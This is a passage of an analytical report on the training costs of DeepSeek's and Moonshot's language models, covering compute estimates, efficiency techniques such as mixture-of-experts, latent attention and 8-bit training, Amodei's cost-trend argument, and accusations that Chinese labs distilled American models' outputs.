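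Some sceptics also object that V3 performs too well for a model trained with so little compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, took about twice as much compute and does significantly worse on benchmarks. It attributes the difference to V3's better model design and perhaps also to better data. Moonshot's later results make this more plausible. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot trained that model on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3. Both companies could be understating how many tokens they used, but two separate developers have now reported strong models at this level of compute.

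The check also can't show whether DeepSeek used H800s or the unrestricted H100s, because both chips have the same peak speed. It covers only the successful run, so a large number of failed attempts would not affect the result.

### The estimate for R1

Before DeepSeek published a training cost for R1, Epoch AI estimated one from details in the original R1 paper. In each step of the reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch, software grades the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The number of tokens the model writes is therefore:

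steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer

Epoch AI used graphs in the paper to estimate that training took about 8,000 steps and that answers averaged 4,000 tokens. The paper did not state the number of questions or answers per step, so Epoch AI used the values from earlier DeepSeek research, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. Multiplying these figures gives about 2 trillion tokens. Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter instead of six, because relating a token to thousands of earlier ones takes a lot of computation in V3's design. The total is 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of the compute used for V3's pre-training, and would cost about $1 million at the same utilization.

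The batch size was the largest uncertainty. If DeepSeek had used 512 questions per step, the cost would have been half as high. But the calculation covers only R1-Zero, the preliminary model, and R1 went through a second phase of reinforcement learning of unknown size. Epoch AI kept its estimate of $1 million for all of R1's added training and thought it was about as likely to be too high as too low.

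It also checked the result against DeepSeek's prices. Generating 2 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million at V3's full API price of $1.10 per million tokens, or $600,000 at the discounted price of $0.30. The $1 million estimate falls within that range.

DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, so the estimate was more than three times too high. For R1-Zero alone, Epoch AI's figure implies about 500,000 GPU-hours, about five times the 101,000 that DeepSeek reported. A batch one-fifth as large would explain the difference if the chips were as busy as in pre-training. If they were less busy, the batch would have to be even smaller.

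Outsiders can estimate the cost of pre-training more accurately than that of reinforcement learning because the pre-training formula has only two inputs, and DeepSeek published both for V3. For R1's reinforcement learning, Epoch AI multiplied four numbers to estimate how many tokens were used, and it had to guess two of them. This uncertainty matters more as developers spend more on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

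### What published weights can confirm

With an open-weight model, anyone can verify the number of parameters. Developers publish the weights with a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions. Epoch AI used V3's file to count the parameters in its experts. The model has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and every expert contains three tables of numbers measuring 2,048 by 7,168:

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion

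That leaves 18 billion of the 671 billion parameters for the rest of the model, which is reasonable because nearly all of such a model's parameters are in its experts.

The same calculation works for Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of technical data on the model, lists 92 expert layers with 896 experts each, and tables of weights measuring 3,072 by 3,584. With three tables per expert, that makes 2.72 trillion parameters, close to the 2.78 trillion total. In each layer, a token uses 16 of these experts plus two larger ones that all tokens share. Across all layers, the experts a token uses contain about 61 billion parameters. Most of the other 43 billion active parameters are in the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. Researchers can do this kind of work without Moonshot's help. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), for example, added K3 to a census of model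 designs shortly after Moonshot published the weights and configuration.

The other inputs are much harder to verify, because the weights contain no record of how the developer produced them.

| Input | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | They can count them in the published weights |
| Active parameters | They can calculate them from the configuration file |
| Training tokens | Only whether the number is plausible for the model's size and performance |
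| Chip type and number | Almost nothing |
| GPU-hours | Only a minimum, which they can calculate from the compute and peak speed |
| Discarded runs | Nothing |

Outsiders could also measure the training speed. DeepSeek's claim of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens means each chip processed about 1,500 tokens per second. Another company with a cluster of H800s could build a model with V3's published dimensions, train it for an hour and see whether its chips came close to that speed. The company would need training software about as good as DeepSeek's, so a slower result would not prove the claim false. A similar speed would confirm the GPU-hours per token, leaving the number of tokens as the main uncertainty.

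### Models with less disclosure

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4 than about V3. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and a smaller version, V4-Flash, with 13 billion active. It gives the number of training tokens for both, but its chapters on design, infrastructure and pre-training don't give the number of training chips, the GPU-hours or the cost. DeepSeek tested one piece of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but doesn't say in those chapters which it used to train the model.

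Outsiders can therefore calculate V4's pre-training compute but not its utilization. The table below converts the compute of several models into GPU-hours at V3's speed, then into dollars at $2 per GPU-hour. Only V3's hours come from the developer, and for Kimi K3 even the number of tokens is an assumption.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
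| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $16 million |
| Kimi K3 (hypothetical) | 104 billion | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 15 million | $30 million |

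V4-Pro may have cost more than the table indicates, because its training went less smoothly than V3's. DeepSeek describes repeated loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. In response, its software returned the model to a recently saved state and temporarily switched to a more stable method, which made training about 20 percent slower while in use. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the total overhead negligible but does not say how often the software did this. The table also leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

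Even so, the estimates fit what is known about DeepSeek's finances. Training the two V4 models cost about $20 million by these estimates, or 12 percent of the $170 million that the company reportedly spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

The disputed $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking came from an unnamed source. K2's pre-training would have cost about $4.8 million at V3's speed, and InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot used H800s, the same type of chip used for V3. The $4.6 million therefore probably covers K2's pre-training, with or without some later training, and not the added reasoning training alone. The match doesn't independently confirm the figure, because the source could have used the same formula.

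Moonshot has published less about K3's training. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's total and active parameter counts. But according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article by Tencent's technology news service published on Wallstreetcn, Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips, the total tokens or the GPU-hours for the main pre-training run. The news service guesses that Moonshot has several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

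The $30 million in the table is therefore only an example of what K3 might have cost. The 30 trillion tokens are an assumption, chosen to be close to V4's total. At V3's speed, each trillion tokens would cost about $1 million for a model of K3's size, so 15 trillion would cost about $15 million and 50 trillion about $50 million. The 15 million GPU-hours would take 8,000 chips about 11 weeks, which is compatible with Wallstreetcn's guess.

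Moonshot claims 2.5 times better scaling efficiency for K3 than for K2, but that doesn't justify dividing the $30 million by 2.5, because better scaling efficiency doesn't reduce the number of operations per token. Testing the efficiency claim would require Moonshot's results from training both designs with the same amount of compute.

The example can still rule out some claims. If Moonshot did use 30 trillion tokens, K3's pre-training could not realistically have been as cheap as V3's. Completing it in 2.7 million H800 hours would require 98 percent utilization, even at the peak speed of the faster version.

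### What would make the claims auditable

Outsiders can do the basic check if a developer publishes the number of training tokens, the chip model, the number of chips, the GPU-hours and the number format. DeepSeek published all of these for V3 except the exact version of the H800. This is more than outsiders know about most leading American models. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI labels its estimate for Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, "high-precision" because it could use the parameter count and the size of the dataset. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had to estimate compute from the company's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate cannot be used to check the cost claim, because it is based on that claim.

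Epoch AI does not appear to have published estimates for V4 or K3. It could use the same method for V4 as it did for Doubao-pro, because V4's parameter count and number of training tokens are public. For K3, it would have to guess the number of training tokens.

Publishing more numbers would not help if the developer were willing to lie consistently. An auditor with access to the training data and saved versions of the model could repeat short, randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results. DeepSeek has already built some of what this requires, because it designed V4's software to produce exactly the same numbers each time it repeats a calculation, mainly to help its engineers find faults. An auditor could use this to confirm that a given stretch of data turned one saved version into the next, and measure the training speed at the same time. Developers treat their training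 data as a trade secret, so they would probably accept such an audit only from someone bound to confidentiality.

Repeating parts of the successful run would not reveal discarded runs or experiments. An auditor would need records of everything the cluster did during the project, or accounts that show total spending on computing. Epoch AI used such accounts in its comparison for Z.ai and MiniMax. The total includes failed runs, whether or not the company mentions them, and gives an upper limit on what the final runs could have cost. However, the accounts can't show how much any single model cost.

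## How can a strong model be trained for less?

DeepSeek trained V3 with about one eleventh of the GPU-hours that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's chips worked only slightly faster than Meta's, so nearly all of the saving came from doing less arithmetic.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many of the techniques behind their models. Some reduce the computation needed for training or use more of the chips' capacity, while others mainly make the finished model cheaper to run. American companies were also cutting their training costs in these years, and the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 looks much less exceptional compared with that trend than compared with Llama.

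### Fewer operations for each token

In most of V3's layers, the router picks eight of 256 specialised experts for each token. One more, which DeepSeek calls the shared expert, works on every token. It can learn the processing that almost all text needs, so the specialised experts don't each have to learn it.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one of V3's size would need about 18 times as many operations per token as V3 does. This ratio overstates the saving, because a dense model could probably match V3's performance with fewer parameters. But Llama, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, performs worse than V3, which suggests that the real saving is still large, although the two models were also trained on different data.

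The design works badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, which makes the router favour them even more, and chips holding the other experts sit idle. The older remedy is to penalise uneven choices during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones by a fixed amount. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this gives better results than penalties alone.

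### A smaller memory for earlier text

Attention is the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, an attention layer computes a key, which other tokens can match against, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The layer compares the current token with all the earlier keys and adds up the values, giving the best matches the most weight. The chip stores the old keys and values in the KV cache to avoid computing them again for each new token. This cache grows with the length of the text and can fill much of the chip's memory.

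Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the cache by storing one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructing the keys and values from it when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that MLA shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 percent in DeepSeek's models. Kimi K3 also uses MLA. The newsletter codepointer calculates that one of K3's MLA layers stores 1,152 bytes per token, compared with 49,152 bytes for ordinary attention (*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*).

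MLA saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, attention in V3 takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B. MLA therefore does little to explain V3's low pre-training cost of $5.3 million. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model generates a very large number of answers. MLA may also have made V3 better for its size. In DeepSeek's earlier experiments, it outperformed two common ways of shrinking the cache, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results.

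### Getting more work from each H800

Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and store them in half the memory. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can force the software to scale down all the others until the small ones are rounded to zero. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time.

Another weakness of the H800 in 8-bit work is that it adds up the products with only about 14 bits of precision. In a test adding 4,096 products at a time, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2 percent. It fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek then trained 8-bit and 16-bit versions of two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens each. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.25 percent between the two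 versions. DeepSeek kept attention and several other sensitive operations in more precise formats, so V3's training gained less than the full factor of two.

Communication was the larger problem, because moving data between V3's experts took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's DualPipe method divides the work into small pieces and pairs them so that a chip calculates one piece while the data for another is being moved.

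DeepSeek also designed its routing to suit its network. Each chip could exchange data at 160 gigabytes per second with others in the same server, but at only 50 with chips in other servers. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to sending each token to at most four servers. The token crossed the slow network once for each server, and the fast links then carried it to the right experts. DeepSeek estimates that this arrangement could support up to 13 experts per token, instead of eight, with no added communication overhead.

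Since DeepSeek's chips ran only about as fast as Meta's, the engineering probably did little more than make up for the communication between chips that a mixture of experts requires. But it was essential to the low cost. If using 16-bit arithmetic and failing to overlap communication with computation had each halved V3's training speed, its advantage over Llama would have fallen from about elevenfold to about threefold.

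### Reinforcement learning without a value model

Reinforcement learning requires measuring whether an answer was better than expected. The common method, PPO, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict how well the main model will do. The value model is often as large as the main one, so it greatly increases the memory and computation needed.

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value model and compares answers to the same question with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If the model writes 64 answers, 16 of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one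 about −0.58.

GRPO accounts for almost none of V3's low training cost, because V3's post-training cost only $10,000. It is more relevant to R1, which took $294,000 of additional training. Without a PPO run of the same size for comparison, nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much more R1's additional training would have cost with PPO.

### Attention for very long texts

Ordinary attention takes a lot of computation when a text is long, because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek and Moonshot have approached this problem differently.

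DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a small trained component, the indexer, to pick the earlier tokens that look most relevant. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes a version that selects up to 2,048 positions. In a text of a million tokens, the model applies full attention to only about one earlier token in 500. The total saving is smaller because the indexer also uses some computation to find those tokens.

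V4 combines this kind of selection with compression. It keeps nearby text in detail and distant text in a coarser form, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). DeepSeek also made V4's experts sparser, so V4-Pro uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5 percent for V3. DeepSeek aimed much of the redesign at making million-token texts affordable for users, and V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's.

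Each of the parallel units in a layer of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) keeps one table of 128 by 128 numbers instead of storing a separate key and value for each token. When a new token arrives, the unit shrinks the numbers already in the table, with a separate rate for each row. It then removes most of what the table already holds under the new token's key and writes in the new value. Because the table stays the same size, the work per token doesn't increase as the text gets longer.

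Moonshot first tested KDA in a 48-billion-parameter model, Kimi Linear, in October 2025. On two artificial memory tasks, KDA needed about a third as many training steps to reach full accuracy as an earlier design with a single fading rate. But KDA's fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a long text, so K3 combines 69 KDA layers with 24 MLA layers, which can look up any earlier token.

codepointer calculates that this mixture cuts K3's cache by at most 3.9 times compared with using MLA in every layer. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens it takes more memory, because the tables are there from the start. The effect on training cost is limited too. Moonshot trained K3 mostly on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and used longer ones, up to a million, only in a final phase, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

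### K3's changes to layers and experts

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer receives only that total. In a network with 93 layers, later additions can obscure useful early results. K3's attention residuals let a layer draw selectively on earlier results. Keeping every layer's output available would take too much memory and communication, so Moonshot grouped the layers into eight blocks. Raschka writes that the technique gives small but consistent improvements and adds about 4 percent to the cost of training. It saves money only if faster learning offsets that added cost.

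*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) offers some outside support for the idea. It describes a modified version in which layers choose among the changes that earlier layers made, and tests it on models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. The largest model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 8.2 percent lower than that of an ordinary design. The paper tested a different version on models much smaller than K3, so it doesn't confirm Moonshot's results for K3.

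K3 also has 896 specialised experts per layer, compared with 384 in K2, and uses 16 for each token instead of eight. Doubling the number of active experts would normally double the data sent to them. Moonshot avoided this by compressing each token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it, so the amount per layer is the same as in K2. The total across all layers is still higher because K3 has more of them. Nvidia proposed this compression technique in January 2026, according to Wallstreetcn.

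With so many experts, DeepSeek's method of adjusting each bias in fixed steps becomes hard to tune, because large steps overshoot and small ones take too long. Moonshot's quantile balancing uses the router's scores for one batch to calculate the bias that would have given each expert exactly its share of the tokens. Neurohive reports that the loads even out within a few training steps.

### What the 2.5-fold claim measures

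Moonshot attributes K3's claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to all these changes together, along with better training methods and data. Neurohive explains that K2's design needs about 2.5 times as many operations as K3's to reach the same loss on text that Moonshot kept out of the training data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes the gain as model improvement for a given amount of compute, which readers could mistake for a claim that K3 is 2.5 times better.

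K2 is a demanding baseline because Moonshot had already trained it with an improved version of Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters so that it learns more from each token, as *Kimi K2* describes. The 2.5-fold gain is in addition to the gain from Muon.

The saving in chip time could be smaller than 2.5-fold, however, because the measure counts operations rather than GPU-hours, and K3's extra layers require more communication. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee equally large gains in coding or reasoning. Because Moonshot changed the data as well as the design, the result may depend on which text it used for the measurement. If that text resembled K3's new training data more than K2's, the gain would look larger than it is.

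No outside group appears to have reproduced the figure. A programmer has published *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* on GitHub, but it runs only small models and leaves out training on a large cluster. Outsiders could test the architecture by training both designs at several sizes on public data, but they can't measure how much Moonshot's data contributed because the company hasn't released it.

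Even if the claim is right, K3 was not cheap to train by K2's standards, because each training token takes more than three times as much computation as it did for K2. Moonshot seems to have used the gain to build a stronger model.

### Amodei's trend argument

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies regularly find ways to lower the cost of a given level of performance, then spend as much as before or more on a better model. Most of these improvements cut the cost by a factor of perhaps 1.2, some by a factor of two, and a few by a factor of ten. The rising budgets of American companies therefore don't show how quickly the cost of any fixed level of performance is falling.

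Amodei guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. He therefore expected a model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o to cost a third to a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, a difference equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. Combining the two factors, V3 could have cost about an eighth as much as the American models without beating the trend. Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He said the same in a ChinaTalk interview, while acknowledging that V3 contained important innovations.

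Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter chip controls. His fourfold rate is also a guess. The only measurement he gives is a 2020 estimate by his former team at OpenAI of 1.68-fold progress a year. That estimate came from image-recognition systems and counted only gains from better algorithms.

A later study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is more relevant to language models. It analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold, so Amodei's guess is high but plausible. Moonshot released K2 and K3 a year apart, so the 2.5-fold gain it claims between them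 would be close to this general rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a final training run. If the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of r each year, and the price of computing stays the same, the cost of matching the model after t years is:

cost = $100 million ÷ rᵗ

If the cost falls fourfold each year, the matching run should cost $25 million after 12 months (t = 1). The table also shows how long the cost of a $30 million model would take to fall to V3's $5.6 million.

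| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | Cost of matching a $100 million model after 12 months | Time for $30 million to fall to $5.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | OpenAI's 2020 estimate | $60 million | 39 months |
| 2.5 | Moonshot's claim for K3 over K2 | $40 million | 22 months |
| 2.8 | Ho and colleagues | $35 million | 19 months |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | $25 million | 15 months |

The $30 million stands in for the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei says was "a few $10M's". Sonnet was trained roughly seven to ten months before V3, a shorter gap than any in the last column. An equally good model trained at V3's cost would therefore have been ahead of the trend at all four rates, so Amodei's case depends on V3 being weaker than Sonnet.

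If we apply Amodei's factor of two for V3's weaker performance and a gap of eight and a half months, Sonnet should have cost about 5.3 times as much as V3 at the fourfold annual rate, and 4.2 times as much at the 2.8-fold rate. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the actual ratio was 5.4, which would put V3 almost exactly on Amodei's trend and somewhat ahead of the slower one. But the ratio was 3.6 if Sonnet cost $20 million, and about 9 if it cost $50 million. The trend can explain most of V3's low cost, and perhaps all of it, but Sonnet's cost is too uncertain to tell whether DeepSeek did slightly better or slightly worse than expected.

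Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3. Even if costs fell fourfold each year, they would fall by a factor of just 1.8 in that time, far short of V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama. The gap is partly due to Meta's choice of a dense design. DeepSeek was well ahead of Meta in efficiency, but this is little evidence of its position relative to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Did scarce chips make Chinese labs more efficient?

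Others, such as Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, argue that export controls forced Chinese developers to find savings that richer American companies didn't need to look for. In an interview with Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, he says Chinese labs reduced the complexity of attention calculations "by an order of magnitude" because they had less computing power, while American labs at first just used more of it.

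DeepSeek's work on the H800 is the best evidence for this view. The chip's links within a server are slower than the H100's, and DeepSeek wrote low-level code to get the most out of them. Wallstreetcn makes a similar point about K3, suggesting that Moonshot has no large supply of Nvidia's newest systems, which connect 72 chips at high speed. A company without many of these systems has a strong reason to reduce communication between chips.

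But this kind of work mostly recovers lost speed. V3's large saving came from its sparse design, which would help a company with any number of chips. DeepSeek's slowest links were those between servers, and H100 clusters commonly use the same 50-gigabyte-per-second connections, so American engineers training a model like V3 would have faced much of the same problem.

Amodei rejects the scarcity argument. He writes that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of resources than American companies, so export controls were not the main reason for its innovations. He guesses that the major American companies had no more than two or three times as many chips. That guess relies on the disputed count of 50,000 chips for DeepSeek, and even a twofold or threefold gap could give a company a reason to economise. The history of the techniques is better evidence against Burke. The compressed experts in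 K3 came from Nvidia, which makes the chips and so was unlikely to run short of them. And since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their designs, Burke can't show that they were slower to adopt efficient attention.

Epoch AI's best guess in early 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. This is evidence against the idea that scarcity put Chinese companies ahead, which would mean they needed less compute than American ones to reach the same performance at the same date. But the estimate is one analyst's judgement, and Chinese developers have changed their designs a great deal since then.

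A more distinctive advantage may be how openly Chinese companies share their methods. K3 uses DeepSeek's MLA, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, traces K3's approach to balancing experts back to V3. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. According to Raschka, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA with sparse attention and a design for connecting layers that DeepSeek used in V4. Each company avoids repeating some of the research that the others have already paid for. American labs can read the same papers, so the published techniques are unlikely to give Chinese developers a lasting lead in training efficiency.

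## How much of the saving comes from training on American models' outputs?

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, explains almost none of the low cost of V3's final training run. It probably saved Chinese developers some research and data costs, and it may have made their models better for the money, but the size of both effects is uncertain. American companies have published detailed figures for how much output Chinese developers collected from their models. The evidence on how much the developers gained is weaker, consisting mostly of official assertions and expert guesses.

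### How distillation through an API works

A developer collects a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them through an API to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. After discarding the bad answers, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token. Developers call this training step supervised fine-tuning, and it works the same way with answers written by people.

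A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents describes a small project of this kind (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

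A student model picks up its teacher's formats and phrases most easily. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains that some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because they have learned clusters of words that appear regularly in Claude's outputs. Reasoning traces, the long intermediate working that a model writes before it answers, are more valuable. Lambert thinks a developer would find it very hard to train on the answers without them.

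Developers can also copy skills an agent needs, such as planning a task. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such work. A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts, and reinforcement learning can then train the student to score higher.

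### What R1's 800,000 examples show

This kind of training can use a tiny fraction of the data needed for pre-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI assumes that they averaged 8,000 tokens, which makes 6.4 billion in total, or about one for every 2,300 used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek trained on the examples twice, which at V3's training speed would take about 2,300 GPU-hours and cost $4,600.

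Epoch AI takes this as a sign that limited fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and suggests that companies such as OpenAI may keep their traces secret for this reason. But about 600,000 of the examples came from a partly trained version of DeepSeek's own reasoning model, and the other 200,000 from V3's post-training, so they are not evidence that DeepSeek copied o1.

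Buying the same amount of text from OpenAI would have been affordable. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, 6.4 billion tokens would have cost $384,000. But the buyer would not have seen all the text it paid for, because OpenAI charged for o1's reasoning without showing it in full.

The 800,000 examples would have been of little use without V3. Epoch AI argues that most of the difficulty in making a reasoning model like R1 is in getting a strong, cheap base model. Reinforcement learning depends on the model solving some problems by itself, since a model that almost always fails has few successes to learn from. Training on a few billion copied tokens can teach a model to use its knowledge in a new way, but it can't supply the knowledge V3 gained from 14.8 trillion tokens.

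### The companies' disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. It wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI said DeepSeek was using these outputs to train the next generation of R1, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Outputs used for that purpose would not have reduced the cost of the original R1.

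In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
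|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 percent of the total. That could still supply a useful part of a fine-tuning set, which Lambert puts at around a million prompts. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could fill several sets.

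Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and in some cases observations from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. While MiniMax's campaign was still running, Anthropic saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. But the allegations are specific, and OpenAI described similar conduct by DeepSeek on its own systems. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) says Google also reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. These disclosures make large-scale collection of American models' outputs very likely.

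The reported numbers have since grown. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on operations it had disrupted since the previous December. The report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and kept its replies as training data. This would give them good prompts, which Lambert considers harder to get than answers.

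### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

The US government took up the accusations on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists as NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026).

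Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But he also acknowledged that these models can't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

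On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation went further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai developer StepFun, and wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

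The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1 percent of V3's pre-training data. But R1's examples suggest that a small amount of text can matter a great deal, so the low total doesn't disprove the agencies' claim.

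The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" obtained through distillation. The figure does omit data, along with most other costs. But to spend $5.6 million on outputs alone, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 93 billion tokens at o1's high price, or 15 times as much text as it used to fine-tune R1. The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent on developing the teacher models. That would be a reasonable measure of how much DeepSeek benefited from others' work, but DeepSeek didn't pay it.

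### Do the dates in the advisory fit?

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the listed models came out.

| Models on the list | Release | DeepSeek models they could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
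| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, two Gemini 2.5 previews | February to May 2025 | Only updated versions |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 | Only versions from after mid-2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear | Unclear |

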